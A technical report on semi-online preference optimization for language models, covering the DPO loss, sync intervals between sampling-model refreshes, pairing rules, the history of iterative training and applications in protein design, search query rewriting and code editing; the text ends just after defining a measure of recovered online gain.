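# Semi-online preference optimization: how often a language model's training samples need refreshing

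## What do offline, semi-online and online training mean?

Semi-online preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses that the model itself wrote. Offline training collects the responses once, before the first update. Online training collects new ones for every update, from the newest version of the model. Semi-online training collects a new set once every several updates and uses that set until the next one. All three happen during post-training, which takes a model pretrained to continue text and teaches it to answer questions.

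### Policies, preference pairs and the training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $n$ tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

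Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks an action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. An update changes $\theta$ slightly, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

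A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking one as better. The better response is called chosen, $y_c$, and the other rejected, $y_r$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person can judge between two answers without being able to write a good one.

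Human labels are still slow and expensive, so many training runs use a stand-in. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers fit it to human comparisons, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

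Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. In mathematics, a verifier can serve the same purpose. This rule-based program compares the response's final answer with the known one and marks it as right or wrong.

The training loop then has four steps: sample, score, pair, update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. A copy of the model writes several responses to each prompt. For everyday chat requests, a reward model scores the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. For mathematics problems, the program picks one correct and one incorrect response at random. If the responses are all correct or all incorrect, no pair exists and the program skips the prompt. The pairs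 go to the trainer, the program that computes the loss and updates the parameters.

Training therefore uses two copies of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the trainer on 32 graphics processors and the sampling model, which writes the responses, on 8 others. The sampling model changes only when the trainer sends it new parameters, and the rest of this report is about how often that happens.

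### The DPO loss

Earlier pipelines fitted a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip both steps and train on the pairs directly. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), begins from the same goal as those pipelines, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

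$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses lies from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. For any given reward this problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

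where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But solve the equation for the reward and the result is $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, whose last term is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term cancels. Put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, take minus the logarithm of the probability that the label is right, and the DPO loss follows:

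$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each response has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. The loss subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. The larger the result, the smaller the loss.

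Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so the worse answer starts out likelier. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Some updates later the policy gives the chosen response −38 and the rejected one −46. The chosen response has gained 4 (it is about 55 times likelier than under the reference model) and the rejected one has lost 6 (about 400 times less likely), so the gap is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. With $\beta = 0.01$ the same change in the policy reduces the loss only to 0.644, so the policy must move much further from the reference model to reach the same loss. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for chat.

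A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27. It would be 0.73 if the policy had moved by the same margin in the wrong direction. A pair therefore has less effect as the policy orders it correctly by a wider margin.

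The DPO loss contains the policy and the reference model, but no term for the model that wrote the two responses. Lanchantin and colleagues count this as an advantage, because DPO can use responses from any source. But they also note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much the expected reward rises when the loss falls. The expected reward is an average over the responses the policy writes now, whereas the pairs may come from an earlier version of the policy or from a different model.

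### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are policy-gradient methods that raise the probability of responses that did better than average and lower that of the rest, without forming pairs. The advantage $A$ measures "better than average". PPO estimates it with an extra trained model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, so in a group of four with two correct answers, the correct ones get +0.5 and the others −0.5. Both methods need samples from a nearly current model. To reuse a batch for more than one update, they multiply by the importance ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. If a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and has 0.24 now, $\rho = 1.2$, which corrects for the token being too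 rare in the batch. This works while the two models are similar, but as they diverge, the ratios become extreme and the variance of the estimate grows without bound (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). PPO therefore maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four updates per batch as common practice. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on samples from the current model, arguing that the proof behind PPO's ratio relies on an advantage for each single token, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response.

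### Counting the refreshes

The sync interval $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, because the sampling model receives the new parameters after every update, and offline when $s = \infty$, because it never receives them. Lanchantin and colleagues call training with any value in between "semi-online".

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the number of annotation phases $F$, the number of times in a run that new responses are collected and labelled. For a run of $T$ updates, the interval is then $s = T/F$. The conversion is shown below for a run of 600 updates, the length used in the paper for a task of summarising Reddit posts.

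| Sync interval $s$ | Annotation phases $F$ | Oldest sample in use, in updates | Name in Lanchantin and colleagues | Name in Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | online | on-policy |
| 10 | 60 | 9 | semi-online | online |
| 100 | 6 | 99 | semi-online | online |
| 300 | 2 | 299 | semi-online | online |
| ∞ | 1 | 599 | offline | offline |

Dividing 600 by infinity gives zero, but we set $F = 1$ in the last row because an offline run still needs one collection before it starts. The row above it is the smallest possible step away from offline training, with one collection at the start and another at the halfway mark.

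The third column gives the staleness of the samples, which is the number of updates the model has had since it generated them. Staleness rises from zero just after a refresh to $s - 1$ just before the next. A sample with a staleness of 99 may be close to what the current model would write or far from it, depending on how much each update changes the policy.

The value of $s$ doesn't determine the amount of data either. Xu and colleagues held the total number of pairs constant and divided it among the phases. With their batch of 16 pairs per update, 600 updates use 9,600 pairs, split into two sets of 4,800 when $F = 2$ and 600 sets of 16 when $F = 600$. Without a constant total, a run with more phases would also have more labels, and nobody could tell which of the two had helped.

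Whether $s$ or $F$ is more useful depends on who or what labels the responses. If a team hires people, each phase means organising another round of work, so the team will want to keep $F$ small. If a reward model does the labelling, the main burden is computation, which $s$ describes more directly. $F$ also depends on the length of the run, so $s = 10$ means 60 phases in a run of 600 updates and 150 in the 1,500-update chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

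### Online is not the same as on-policy

Training is online if the trainer collects new data while training is under way, and offline if not. Samples are on-policy if the current version of the policy wrote them, and off-policy if not. Xu and colleagues call a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if it trains on samples from the current version throughout. Under these definitions, on-policy training is a special case of online training.

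A semi-online run with $s = 10$ is therefore online in this broad sense but mostly off-policy. In each block of ten updates, the first uses samples from the current model, and the other nine use samples from a model one to nine updates old. If the starting model wrote the pairs for an offline run, the first update is on-policy and every later one is off-policy. With published preference datasets, the samples are usually off-policy from the start because other models wrote the responses.

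Researchers don't always use these terms this strictly. Zhao and colleagues apply the strict rule and class replayed samples from earlier policies as off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the model in training "or a recent checkpoint thereof", which would include many semi-online runs. The meaning of "online" also varies. Xu and colleagues use it for every run with more than one phase, while Lanchantin and colleagues use it only for $s = 1$. The narrower sense is more useful for asking how far a run can move from $s = 1$ before its results get worse.

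### Three things to refresh

The reference model can go out of date as well as the samples. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the starting model both write the responses in the dataset and serve as the reference model in the loss. Once the sampling model is updated, the reference model can either be updated too or stay fixed. Xu and colleagues set the reference model equal to the sampling model and refresh both together. Lanchantin and colleagues did that for mathematics but kept the reference model frozen for chat. The choice changes the loss. In the worked example, refreshing the reference model would reset both ratios to 1 and return the loss for the same pair to 0.693, while refreshing only the samples would bring in new pairs and keep the old reference model.

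The reward model can also be updated on its own schedule. Most runs keep it fixed, although it was trained on responses from an earlier model and the policy may drift towards text unlike anything in that data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weaker model to label data for a stronger one, suggests that this approach may do poorly in online DPO unless the reward model is updated as the policy changes. A mathematics verifier avoids this problem because the right answer doesn't depend on which model attempts the question.

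### The names in use

Iterative DPO is the oldest of the common names for periodic refreshing. In its usual form, as Lanchantin and colleagues describe it, the model trains on the entire dataset, the updated model writes a new set of responses, and the cycle repeats. Their semi-online DPO refreshes after a set number of updates, which can be far more often. Their mathematics set holds roughly 257,000 training problems, so a full pass at 64 to a batch takes about 4,000 updates, while their semi-online runs refresh every 10 or 100. With a small dataset the difference disappears, because a pass through their 1,000 chat prompts takes only 32 updates. *MaPPO* (2025) describes another variant of iterative training, which splits the prompts into equal subsets and for each one freezes the policy, samples from it and then trains. "Batched online" training is another name for the same arrangement and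 emphasizes that new data comes in large lots.

Other groups have since used "semi-online DPO" in much the same sense. In *SVSR* (2026), on reasoning over images, it means refreshing the pairs at scheduled intervals, with a stronger model as judge. In *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), it means a cycle in which the policy writes a batch of protein sequences, property predictors score them, and the trainer runs several offline updates on the scored batch. This setup was attractive partly because sampling and scoring can run as separate jobs from training.

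In asynchronous training, sampling and updating run at the same time on separate processors without waiting for each other, so samples reach the trainer some updates late. This delay depends on the speed of the hardware, whereas in semi-online training it follows from the chosen $s$. A run can be both semi-online and asynchronous, because a sampling model that stays fixed for $s$ updates can answer all the prompts for those updates in parallel while the trainer works. Lanchantin and colleagues present their method as a way to use offline losses like DPO in asynchronous systems.

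Two similar terms have different meanings. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "semi-online reinforcement learning" for training agents to operate phone interfaces, where the agent acts step by step against recordings of expert sessions instead of a live device. "Semi-offline reinforcement learning" comes from *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which mixes model and dataset text within a single response. Each token comes from the model with probability $p_m$ and from a fixed dataset otherwise, so $p_m = 0$ is offline and $p_m = 1$ is online. The probability $p_m$ sets where training falls between the two, as the sync interval does in semi-online training.

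## How does semi-online DPO work, and where did it come from?

Semi-online DPO keeps the DPO loss unchanged and copies the trainer's parameters to the sampling model after every $s$ updates. The rest of the procedure is for getting useful preference pairs from that model, and most of it predates the term "semi-online DPO."

### One interval, step by step

The pseudocode below follows the procedure that Lanchantin and colleagues use for chat and mathematics, for a run of $T$ updates with $N$ responses per prompt.

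```
policy    = starting model
reference = copy of policy
sampler   = copy of policy

for t = 0, 1, ..., T-1:

    if t > 0 and t is a multiple of s:
        sampler = copy of policy
        if refresh_reference:
            reference = copy of policy

    pairs = []
    for each prompt x in the next batch:
        responses = sampler writes N responses to x
        if x is a mathematics problem:
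            right, wrong = verifier sorts responses
            if right is empty or wrong is empty:
                skip x
            else:
                add (random right, random wrong) to pairs
        else:
            scores = reward model scores responses
            add (highest-scoring, lowest-scoring) to pairs

    policy = policy after one gradient step on the
             average DPO loss over pairs, given reference
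```

Setting $s = 1$ gives the online run, and any $s \geq T$ gives the offline one.

In a mathematics run with $s = 100$, an interval covers 6,400 problems, and one pass through the training set takes about 40 intervals. The sampling model, the reference model and any reward model run as separate services alongside the trainer, which sends its new parameters directly from one set of graphics processors to another.

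Unlike the other runs, the chat runs have such a small prompt set that each prompt comes up about 48 times. With $s = 10$, one interval uses about a third of the set, so the sampling model has normally been updated by the time a prompt returns. The policy then trains on the same prompt with different answers to compare.

The sampling model generates responses at a temperature of 1.0, so it draws each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. At lower temperatures, a model favours its most likely tokens more heavily. Lanchantin and colleagues tested their models at 0.6. The sampled responses need to vary because a pair requires two of different quality, and eight near-copies of one answer would get similar scores from the reward model.

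Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, scores chat responses. Math-Verify, a program that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, scores answers to mathematics problems. Before training, Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, which have no final answer to match; multiple-choice questions, which can be guessed without any reasoning; and synthetic problems, which may come with wrong answers. Math-Verify checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument can still be the chosen response.

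### Which problems give a pair

In mathematics, a problem needs at least one correct and one incorrect response. If the sampling model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $N$ independent attempts yield no pair is

$$P(\text{skip}) = p^N + (1-p)^N$$

A problem yields no pair when the model's responses to it are all correct or all wrong. With eight responses, the chance of this is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues found that about half the mathematics prompts in each batch dropped out, so a nominal batch of 64 trains on about 32 pairs. If the model had a one-in-three chance of solving each problem, four responses would leave only 21% of problems without a pair. So unless the model generated very few responses per problem, it must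 have been nearly always right or nearly always wrong on many of them.

This filter depends on the sampling model, so refreshing that model changes which problems the policy can learn from. Suppose the policy's success rate on a hard problem rises from one in fifty to one in five. Eight attempts produce a pair 15% of the time if the old model writes the responses and 83% of the time if the improved model does. Refreshing also removes problems that the policy now nearly always solves. An offline run therefore misses problems that were too hard for the starting model, even if the policy could sometimes solve them by the middle of the run.

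Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over every pair of correct and incorrect responses in a group, instead of using one random pair, and saw no substantial change in performance. A group with three correct and five incorrect responses, for example, has fifteen such pairs. They then added the GRPO loss on the same responses, again with no substantial difference. Both experiments were on mathematics, where a pair of right and wrong answers already has a fairly reliable label.

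### Pairing by score

A reward model ranks the responses instead of sorting them into two groups, so developers have more freedom in choosing the pair. Lanchantin and colleagues pair the best response with the worst, which they prefer for its simplicity and stability. Two groups that adopted semi-online training in 2026 chose other rules. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite search queries at TikTok, and they pair each of the top two responses with each of the bottom two. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* splits the ranking in half and pairs the best of the upper half with the best of the lower half, the second with the second, and so on.

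Suppose that eight responses have scores of 2.9, 2.4, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.6 and −0.3. The three rules then give these pairs:

| Rule | Pairs (chosen vs rejected) | Score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2.9 vs −0.3 | 3.2 |
| Top two against bottom two | 2.9 vs 0.6, 2.9 vs −0.3, 2.4 vs 0.6, 2.4 vs −0.3 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Upper half against lower half | 2.9 vs 1.5, 2.4 vs 1.1, 2.2 vs 0.6, 1.8 vs −0.3 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

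Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest score gap and the most reliable label, but uses only two of the eight responses. Pairing the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half uses all eight, but some gaps are smaller. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response only 55% of the time, so the label carries little information. Both of the 2026 recipes therefore discard pairs whose gap falls below a threshold.

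Wen and colleagues add a rule for the case where the user's original query scores clearly better than every rewrite. The original becomes the chosen response in four pairs, each with a randomly drawn rewrite as the rejected one. The policy didn't write the original query, so the chosen response in each pair is off-policy however recently the sampling model was refreshed. But the policy learns from these pairs when to leave a query alone.

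### Making the updates

Within an interval, the trainer runs standard DPO. Two details of these updates affect whether a run survives.

One is the optimizer, Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into parameter changes. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that a larger value of Adam's small constant epsilon made this rarer. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus epsilon, so that large and small gradients lead to steps of similar length. If epsilon is tiny, even gradients that are mostly noise lead to steps of that length. When a gradient and its running estimate are both one millionth, Adam takes 99% of a full step with an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ but only 1% with $10^{-4}$. When both are one thousandth, Adam still takes 91% of a full step with the larger epsilon. Lanchantin and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ for mathematics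 and $10^{-8}$ for chat.

The other detail is that DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce it while making both responses less likely. In the worked example of the first section, the difference was 10 and the loss 0.313. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen from −42 to −45 and the rejected one's from −40 to −53, the difference and the loss would be the same, but the policy would be less likely to write the chosen response than before training.

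With plain DPO, Wen and colleagues saw the log-probability of the chosen rewrites collapse along with that of the rejected ones. They added two terms to the loss. The first applies to each response separately, pushing the chosen one's log-ratio above a threshold and the rejected one's below it. The second directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a term like the second in mathematics and saw no benefit, which they attributed to the chosen responses losing little probability in their runs. So that term may be worth adding only when a developer sees the chosen responses losing probability.

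### Using pairs once, again, or alongside older ones

In the pseudocode, each batch has newly written responses and the trainer uses them for a single update, so no pair ever comes back.

Many recipes instead build a fixed set at the start of each interval and train on it for a whole pass. Wen and colleagues do this with a set drawn from millions of search sessions, and reset the learning rate to a high value at the start of each new set. A recipe can also make several passes, but the model learns less from the later ones, because a pair gets less weight once the policy orders it correctly.

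A third option is to keep a buffer of preference pairs. In *SVSR*, the work on reasoning over images, the buffer starts with pairs prepared before the DPO stage, and each round adds newly generated ones. The trainer then draws random batches from it for a fixed number of updates. Once the buffer is full, old pairs are removed, either oldest first or according to how much they still contribute to the loss.

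When training mixes old and new pairs, the refresh interval alone doesn't determine how old the data gets. If a buffer holds the last $k$ rounds and each round lasts $s$ updates, its oldest pairs can reach a staleness of $ks - 1$ updates. With $s = 100$ and $k = 3$, that is 299, the same maximum as in a run that refreshes every 300 updates and keeps only the latest round.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a mixture in which the developer generates one batch of samples from the model before starting or resuming DPO, and combines it with existing preference data from other models. A judge is then needed only once per batch rather than throughout training. In such a mixture, the proportion of new data matters as much as its age, but the sync interval doesn't measure that proportion.

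### Human labels in rounds

People were collecting preferences in rounds before DPO existed. In 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which labellers compared texts written by GPT-2, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and PPO trained the policy to score well with the reward model. They worried that a reward model fitted to the starting model's text would misjudge text from a policy that had changed during training, so for summarisation they kept sampling from the policy as it trained, sent the samples to labellers and refitted the reward model.

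That gave their best summaries, but training now depended on a continuous stream of human work, which complicated the software and made labellers' mistakes hard to catch in time. For the future, they recommended a middle course of collecting a batch of labels, training the policy against a frozen reward model, then sampling from the new policy to collect another batch. This is already the semi-online idea, with samples refreshed once per full training run.

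*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, uses the same loop, although most of its comparisons came from models trained on demonstrations and only some from PPO policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the loop about once a week. They gave their best current models to crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward model and the policy on both. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), and took new comparisons from the latest chat model so that the reward model would stay accurate on the kind of text it had to score.

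The schedule in all of this work depended on human labour. A week is a reasonable time to brief labellers, check their answers and retrain a model. Nobody was asking how many gradient updates a batch of comparisons would stay useful for, because there would be few rounds anyway.

### From iterative DPO to the sync interval

When DPO was introduced in 2023, a single offline pass seemed sufficient. Lanchantin and colleagues write that developers widely adopted it for its simplicity, until further comparisons showed that it performed worse than online methods such as PPO. This led to running DPO more than once, with new preference pairs collected between runs.

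In *Some Things Are More Cringe Than Others* (2023), Jing Xu, Andrew Lee and colleagues introduced a preference loss called the pairwise cringe loss. They showed that both it and DPO benefited when the trained model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and training continued on the result. In the same month, Xiong, Dong and colleagues supplied theory for repeated data collection in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They argued that sampling during training helps exploration because the policy can find good responses that a fixed dataset doesn't contain.

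Later work mostly changed how responses were labelled. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model in training judged its own responses, and the best and worst formed the preference pairs for the next round. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to reasoning problems and labelled responses by whether the final answer was correct. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave a reproducible recipe that replaced human labellers with a reward model built from open data. All three follow the usual iterative pattern, typically for only a few rounds.

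Once a program did the labelling, there was no practical need to wait for the end of a dataset. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Shangmin Guo, Biao Zhang and colleagues went to the other extreme, $s = 1$. At every training step, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, another language model picked the better one, and the trainer used the pair immediately. So in 2024 there were well-known recipes at both extremes but little between them, apart from the BPO experiments described in the first section, which varied the number of annotation phases.

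In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues made the gap between refreshes a setting, $s$, measured in updates instead of tying each refresh to the end of the dataset. Their algorithm takes its pairing rules from earlier work, some of it their own, since Weston and Sukhbaatar also co-wrote the cringe-loss, self-rewarding and iterative-reasoning papers. The new setting let them run the same code with $s$ at 1, 10 and 100 in mathematics and at 1, 5 and 10 in chat, alongside an offline run for each. They report that the semi-online runs did about as well as the online ones, and the next section examines those scores.

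### Protein design: borrowing the equivalence

By 2026, other groups were citing that result as a reason to choose periodic refreshing. The clearest case is *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, from March 2026, which concerns proteins instead of text. Inverse folding means finding a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given three-dimensional backbone shape. ProteinMPNN is a widely used model for this. Its developers trained it to recover known sequences, but a designer also wants a protein that dissolves well and survives heat.

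The method uses prediction programs to make those judgements. At the start of each round, the current policy writes eight sequences for each sampled backbone, at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.1 in testing. Separate programs then predict how well each sequence matches the target shape and how soluble or heat-resistant the protein would be. Each property has its own ranking and set of pairs, and the trainer draws evenly from these sets for 600 updates before the next round. Training runs for 20 rounds, or 12,000 updates.

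Several rankings can disagree about the same two sequences, and the loss contains a correction for this. For a pair chosen on property $k$, the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$ becomes

$$w_k\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - m_k\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the property and the margin $m_k$ is proportional to the chosen sequence's combined advantage on all the other properties. If the more soluble sequence also matches the target shape better, $m_k$ is positive and the policy must separate the pair further to reach a given loss. If it matches worse, $m_k$ is negative and a smaller separation will do.

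On a standard test set of crystal structures, the version trained for solubility and shape had a predicted solubility score of 0.884, compared with ProteinMPNN's 0.719. The score for how closely the predicted structure matched the target barely changed, at 0.738 against 0.740. All these scores are computer predictions, and the proteins were not tested in a laboratory.

None of this tests whether semi-online training is as good as online training. The paper justifies the method by citing Lanchantin and colleagues as having shown that the two are equally effective. Its main experiments compare the finished model with other design models. An appendix tracks the model's quality across rounds, but compares it with a different way of combining the properties. Neither comparison includes a fully online run or a different refresh interval.

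The cited experiments also differ greatly from the protein runs they are meant to support. Lanchantin and colleagues report scores for finite intervals of at most 100 updates, while the protein runs use 600. They trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model, whereas ProteinMPNN is a specialised network that fills in amino acids in random order. Their learning rate was one millionth, and the protein runs use five times that, so the policy may well move further between refreshes. The protein results do show that 20 rounds of 600 updates can produce a useful model, but whether 200 rounds of 60 would produce a better one is an open question.

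The choice still makes practical sense, because several of the scorers are large neural networks, including structure predictors, and would take a lot of compute to run inside the training loop. *SVSR*, from April 2026, gives data staleness as its reason for refreshing and treats the frequency as another setting to tune.

### Products that retrain on what users do

Wen and colleagues give the fullest account of semi-online preference training in a live product, a query rewriter for TikTok search. When a user searches after watching a video, a seven-billion-parameter model rewrites the query in light of that video, and the search engine uses the rewrite as an additional signal for ranking results. Nobody can label a rewrite as correct, so the reward comes from the search engine's relevance model and logs of user behavior. A rewrite scores well if it makes the relevance model rate videos that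 users clicked on above videos they ignored and videos picked at random.

Before launch, the team trained in four phases on about 2.4 million examples from four weeks of logs. At the start of each phase, the latest policy generated new rewrites and the reward function scored them. The trainer then made one pass over the resulting pairs. The average reward on evaluation data after the four phases was 1.144, 1.167, 1.192 and 1.231. Wen and colleagues interpret the steady gains as a sign that new samples keep adding good rewrites that the earlier ones lacked. They may be right, but more training on the original pairs might also have raised the reward, and they report no such run.

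After launch, the team switched to a weekly schedule. Each week it trains the deployed model for one phase on a new slice of logs, and an automatic check compares the resulting candidate with the deployed model on the following week's logs. The candidate replaces the deployed model only if three reward measures all improve and four stability measures, such as average length, stay within set limits. Over five months the team trained 20 candidates and promoted 16. Of the other four, three failed on stability and one failed because its main reward had fallen.

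A week of this training involves tens of thousands of gradient updates, so the interval is hundreds of times longer than the $s = 100$ in the mathematics experiments. Wen and colleagues say their experience is consistent with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap to on-policy training. But their ablations don't test that finding, since they vary only the reward, the model size, the loss and how the search engine uses the rewrite. They instead justify the weekly schedule by arguing that the meaning of queries drifts slowly enough for a weekly update to keep up.

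Cursor, which makes a code editor, refreshes much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer, its coding model, on the behaviour of its users. The system turns billions of tokens of users' interactions with the deployed model into reward signals, for example from whether a user keeps an edit. The trainer updates the model, and the team tests the new version for regressions before it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

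This method uses reinforcement learning from user feedback instead of DPO, but the loop is the same, with the deployed product as the sampling model. Jackson and colleagues want a short loop so that the data comes from the model being trained or a close version of it. Their feedback signal is noisy and needs large batches, and they expect that older samples would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison with users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The comparison measures the effect of training on user feedback as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a five-hour cycle works better than a daily one.

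Cursor had used the approach earlier for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Cursor, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which leaves a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions. ZenML (2025), which keeps a database of language models in production, reports that data from a new Tab model is ready for training one and a half to two hours after release.

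The two companies get their labels from different sources. TikTok's reward function can score any rewrite at any time using existing logs, so the team can produce new samples without showing them to anyone. Cursor has to deploy a model to learn how users react to it, but collecting the data then takes no extra effort. Neither schedule converts easily into $s$, because both are based on elapsed time. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of updates in a cycle.

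### Who refreshed what, and how often

The table lists the schedules in chronological order. The interval in the last row, from *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is for refreshing the reference model, not the samples.

| Work | What is refreshed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Samples, human labels, reward model | Throughout training for summaries; batches recommended for later work |
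| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Samples, human labels, reward model | About weekly |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Samples, human labels, reward model | Labels in weekly batches |
| Iterative DPO, 2023–24 (Jing Xu, Xiong, Yuan, Pang, Dong and their colleagues) | Samples and pairs | Once per round, after training on the previous set |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Samples and pairs | Every update |
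| BPO, 2024 | Samples, pairs and reference model | A fixed number of phases per run |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics, 2025 | Samples, pairs and reference model | Every 1, 10 or 100 updates |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat, 2025 | Samples and pairs | Every 1, 5 or 10 updates |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | User feedback and deployed model | 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML |
| *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, March 2026 | Samples and pairs | Every 600 updates, 20 times |
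| Jackson and colleagues, March 2026 | User feedback and deployed model | About every five hours |
| *SVSR*, April 2026 | Part of a buffer of pairs | Every $S$ updates, with $S$ left as a setting |
| Wen and colleagues, June 2026 | Samples and pairs | Once per pass over the data for four phases, then weekly |
| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, October 2026 | Reference model | Every 160 or 320 updates |

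## How much of the online gain does periodic refreshing recover?

Most of the teams in that table chose one schedule and kept to it. Lanchantin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues instead trained the same model several times on different schedules, including a fully offline and a fully online one. Their scores give a direct measure of what a longer interval costs, which is the share of the online gain that a semi-online run recovers:

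$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{semi-online score} - \text{offline score}}{\text{online score} - \text{offline score}}$$

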